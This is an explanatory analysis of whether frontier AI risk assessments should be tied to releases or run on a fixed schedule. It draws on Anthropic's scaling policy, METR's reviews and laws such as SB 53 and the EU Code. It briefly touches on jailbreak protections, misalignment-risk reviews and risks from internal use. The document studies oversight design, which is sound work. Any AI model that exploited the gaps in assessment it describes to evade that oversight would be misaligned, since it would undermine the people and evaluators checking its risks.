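The tests in the last section were all timed to a release date. A release-gated assessment must be finished before a model may be released. A scheduled assessment is done at fixed intervals, such as every three months, and covers whatever models the developer has at the time. The choice between them affects which decisions an assessment can inform, how rushed it is and what happens if the result is bad.

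### Why assess before release

A release gate requires an assessment while someone can still stop the release. The assessor examines the model that customers will get, or one close to it, before anyone outside the company depends on it. OpenAI was in this position when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Requiring an assessment before each release can also give the assessor some leverage, but only if the assessor can block the release. The developer wants to release its model, so an assessor with that power can ask for more time, better access or a missing safeguard. If the developer only has to publish a document by the release date, a critical assessor can embarrass the company but not stop the release.

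Outsiders can also check whether a developer published its assessment by the time it released a model, because the release date is public. They usually don't know when the developer's staff started using the model.

Some of the best evidence that gates make companies work harder comes from Holden Karnofsky, a critic of strict gates. He helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. The old policy required strong protection against jailbreaks before Anthropic could release a model that might help novices make biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) believes the company would not have made its models so resistant without this requirement, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort. One commenter on the post estimated that about ten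 hours' work would still get around any model's protections, but had spent only about five hours thinking about it.

### Greenblatt's case for quarterly reports

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, would prefer companies to report every quarter. His argument is mainly about rules that require companies to disclose information about risk, though he thinks it also applies to other safety requirements.

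Part of the argument is about the quality of the reports. Companies are already in a hurry to release models, and releases are complicated. If a report can delay a release, staff will be under great pressure to finish it on time, even if they do it badly, and safety researchers will waste effort in the rush. The short testing times described in the last section are consistent with this argument.

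A fixed schedule also has deadlines, as Anthropic's teams found when they had to test every three months. But a late quarterly report doesn't delay a product, so fewer people in the company have a reason to rush it, and fewer may mind if it is late.

Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal use, so he shares METR's concern about waiting until release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which reproduces a long statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. An assessment tied to general release would have come about four months after internal use began. Tying assessments to release may also encourage people to think that nothing dangerous happens earlier, and it gives a company a reason not to release its strongest model.

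Greenblatt thinks that requiring a report before internal use would make the rush worse, and that the rules would become complicated as companies found more ways to train and use models internally. Companies would also resist disclosing models they hadn't released. He suggests that quarterly reports could instead cover any internal model that is more than trivially better than the released ones and that staff have used for longer than a set period. Companies could delay publication by a few months unless progress became much faster. He would also accept reports due perhaps a month after each release instead of quarterly ones.

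Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make a related argument for regulating large developers instead of individual models. A model's risks increasingly depend on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, both of which can change without a new model. Their proposal is about whom to regulate, not when to assess, but it fits well with assessing on a fixed schedule because a company, unlike a model, has no release date to which an assessment could be tied.

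### What a schedule takes for granted

If staff start using a new model between two reports, anyone relying on the schedule is using the earlier model's results as evidence about the new one. Greenblatt accepts this as long as progress is slow and continuous enough and the safeguards have enough margin to cover any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally six. This margin is the same safety buffer, defined by future models instead of test scores. If progress became much faster, he says, such a margin would no longer be feasible and reports would have to be more frequent.

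Progress seems to have sped up, at least at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main results of an 11-week investigation by METR, published on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined benchmark index at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Six months at that rate bring as much progress as about 11 months did before, so a company that used to report every six months would have to report about every 3.2 months (between 2.1 and 4, given the uncertainty) to keep the growth between reports the same.

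These figures come from one company and measure general ability, so a particular danger could be growing faster or slower. But the speed-up has surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, had a similar problem in 2025. It was meant to be annual, but within months of the first edition, its editors decided that a yearly report couldn't keep up with AI advances and began publishing shorter updates, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

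Anthropic's first risk report became outdated even faster. The company introduced it with its new policy on 24 February 2026, the same day staff began using the more capable Mythos Preview.

### How heavy the consequences should be

Greenblatt and Karnofsky both worry that requiring an assessment before each release makes assessments worse, Greenblatt because of the deadline and Karnofsky because of what happens to the company if the finding is bad.

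Karnofsky used to be more in favour of strict consequences. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), he described commitments in which a developer names a dangerous ability and the safeguards it would require, and agrees to delay deployment or development if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic's old policy was a commitment of this kind, and people generally took it to require protection against government-backed hackers for the next levels of ability. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much.

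Finding that a model had reached one of those levels could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of them or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. Under the new policy, a risk report is only supposed to describe the current level of risk, which he expects will be easier to do honestly.

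The earlier release example can show how a heavy consequence might defeat a good test. A model that the rough test flags has a 25% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should hold it back. Suppose, though, that accepting the result would also force the developer to pause its other work, at an extra cost of *K*. The developer does better by explaining the result away whenever the chance of danger is below

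(10 + *K*) / 210

If *K* is 50, this is about 29%, so a developer that wants the highest payoff will release the flagged model. Any *K* above 42.5 has the same effect.

A consequence that is too light can also make the test useless. The example so far assumes that the developer cares about the whole loss of 200. If it would bear only a tenth of that, it would hold a model back only when the chance of danger was above 10/30, or about 33%. It would therefore release a flagged model even if holding it back brought no extra loss. An expected penalty of just over 2.5 for releasing a flagged model would be enough to make the developer hold it back, but only if the developer couldn't avoid the penalty by explaining away the flag. Consequences therefore work better when someone other than the developer judges the result.

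Critics of the new policy worry more that the consequences are too light. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied that both documents needed to be flexible.

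Karnofsky doubts that any leading AI company would slow down much because of a voluntary policy, so he sees little loss in giving up the promise. He expects staff to keep working towards published safety goals because missing them would embarrass the company and count against people in performance reviews. He concedes that it is an open question whether this will be as effective as the old commitments.

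His account is good evidence that the threat of a long pause puts pressure on the people who assess risk. It is weaker evidence for removing the commitment to pause, because a bad finding could lead to a smaller step, such as delaying a single release or limiting internal use until a safeguard was ready.

### What Anthropic's current policy requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must include all publicly deployed models, as well as internal ones that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from acting against the company's intentions or from automating research. Other rules apply between reports.

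| What Anthropic has to do | When | What it can still inform |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report | Every 3 to 6 months | Continued use, safeguards and future models |
| Analyse a significantly more capable model | When it deploys the model publicly | The release, if staff finish the analysis beforehand |
| Analyse an internal model that poses significantly greater risks | Within 30 days of reaching that conclusion | Whether to keep using the model or release it |
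| Review earlier decisions to use such models internally | In the next risk report | Later decisions of the same kind |
| Ask outside reviewers to comment | Within 30 days of their receiving the report | Continued use and the next report |

The 30-day period for an internal model starts when Anthropic concludes that the model poses significantly greater risks, and Anthropic has no deadline for reaching that conclusion. Staff could therefore use a model for months before an analysis was due. None of these timing rules requires an assessment before internal use begins, although Anthropic carries out a short review of its own at that point.

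The later review of internal deployments can't change the original decisions, but it requires Anthropic to explain how it made each one and say whether it still looks reasonable given what the company has learned since. Staff who expect to write that explanation may decide more carefully.

The order of approval also limits what outside reviewers can influence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report first. It then goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. Within a week, Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers and asks for comments within 30 days, so the board may have had it for 37 days before the comments arrive. The company says it will try to have the outside review finished first and may require this later.

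The board and trust normally receive a report that the executives have already approved. They must approve it themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on adding little risk to what other developers already cause. Outside review is required only if the trust requests it, or if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information.

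Reviews have taken longer than the policy suggests. The August 2026 report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR reviewed one section 97 days later, on 20 October, and another 113 days later, on 5 November. In the November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

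The October review was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but asked for no redactions. The November review drew on a much deeper investigation, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster.

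Late reviews can still improve future reports. When METR reviewed the February report in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review. In its August report, Anthropic downgraded one of its own February verdicts, according to The Next Web. Unlike a document written for a single release, regular reports give a company a routine occasion to correct itself.

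The November review may also affect Anthropic's pending decision on whether a model has crossed the threshold for automating research. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold, outside review will be required for any risk report that covers the model and leaves out important information.

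### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR has also tried assessing several companies at once on a schedule. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, a period that included the day Anthropic's staff first got access to Mythos Preview. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, without waiting for public releases.

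METR had access to each company's most capable internal models and the reasoning they write before answering. Each company also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which private information it could disclose, and wrote the public report.

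The companies had no right to approve the public report, although METR sent them a draft a week before it planned to publish. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the exercise without anyone announcing that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether other companies started and dropped out, perhaps because they disliked what METR found.

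METR had no release it could delay, so it depended on the companies' cooperation. It acknowledges that this dependence affected its judgement about which redactions to challenge. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but wants future assessments to follow clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

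METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If the next window opens in October or later, at least six and a half months will have passed since the first one closed. That is a long interval, because METR expected some of the risks to grow substantially within months. However, no other outside assessment seems to have covered internal use at so many leading companies.

### When reports fall due under the law

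Rules in California, New York and the European Union combine reports at release with regular updates. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes developers' own safety policies as a foundation for all three. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

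| | At release | On a schedule | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a summary of the risk assessments before or at the same time as deployment | Send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | Report within 72 hours |
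| EU Code | Finish a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and report to the EU's AI Office by then | Update the report at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's SB 53 requires only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to provide the two kinds of summary in the table, but all frontier developers must report serious incidents. The law defines deployment as making a model available to others, so the duty to publish at release doesn't apply when a developer only uses a model internally. The quarterly summaries cover internal use, but the state's Office of Emergency Services may not receive one until three months after staff start using a model, or later if the developer has chosen a longer interval. The office has no power under the law to approve or forbid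 that use.

In one respect, SB 53 comes close to making internal use of a model conditional on a risk assessment. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. But the developer writes the framework itself, and the law doesn't specify which assessment results should stop it from going ahead.

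The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped this ban and followed California's approach more closely.

The European code has the strictest timing for releases. A developer that signs it agrees to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and must finish the full assessment before putting the model on the market. It may send the AI Office the complete report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and provides an interim report immediately. In that case, the assessment can still inform the developer's decision, but the AI Office may not have all the evidence until after the release.

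The code also calls for lighter evaluations during development. The developer sets the points that trigger them, which can depend on time, training computation or how many people have access. Some assessment therefore happens earlier, during training and internal use, without requiring a full report each time.

### Combining a gate with a schedule

A developer can reuse some of its work across releases. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic suggests that a single analysis could cover a broad category of models. A developer could write a thorough report every quarter that states how much more capable a new model could be before the conclusions stopped applying. Before each release, it would then need only a short check that the new model was within that limit. A model that exceeded the limit would need a full assessment before release.

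The saving depends on how often that happens. Suppose a developer releases eight models a year, a full assessment takes 20 working days and a short check takes three. (These numbers are invented.)

| Design | Days of assessment a year | Wait before a release |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment before each release | 160 | 20 days |
| Quarterly assessments only | 80 | None |
| Quarterly assessments and short checks, all models pass | 104 | 3 days |
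| The same, but two models fail the check | 144 | 3 days, or 23 for those two |

If three or more models a year fail the check, the combined design takes more work than fully assessing every release. Like the schedule alone, it therefore works best when progress is steady. When progress jumps, though, the short check can catch a model that falls outside the last quarterly report's predictions.

The same check could take place before wide internal use, as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview did. The company's later problems with the model show that a short check can't replace monitoring. A schedule could also adjust to the pace of progress by requiring a new report after three months or after a set rise in ability, whichever came first. Anthropic's earlier policies had a similar rule based on training computation and time.

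A regulator could give a fixed schedule some of the leverage of a required pre-release assessment by allowing new releases only while the developer's last full report was less than, say, three months old. The developer would then have a commercial reason to report on time, and it could do most of the work well before a launch. The rule would also have to cover large-scale internal use, because otherwise it would put no pressure on a company that planned to keep its best model internal.

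Outside evaluators could also work inside the company continuously. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they will be able to watch models during training and follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them. In October Anthropic began giving similar access to a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

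Evaluators who worked with a company's staff every day wouldn't have to wait for a release or a quarterly deadline to raise a concern, but they might become less critical of those staff. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but acknowledges there are no standards yet for what evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.
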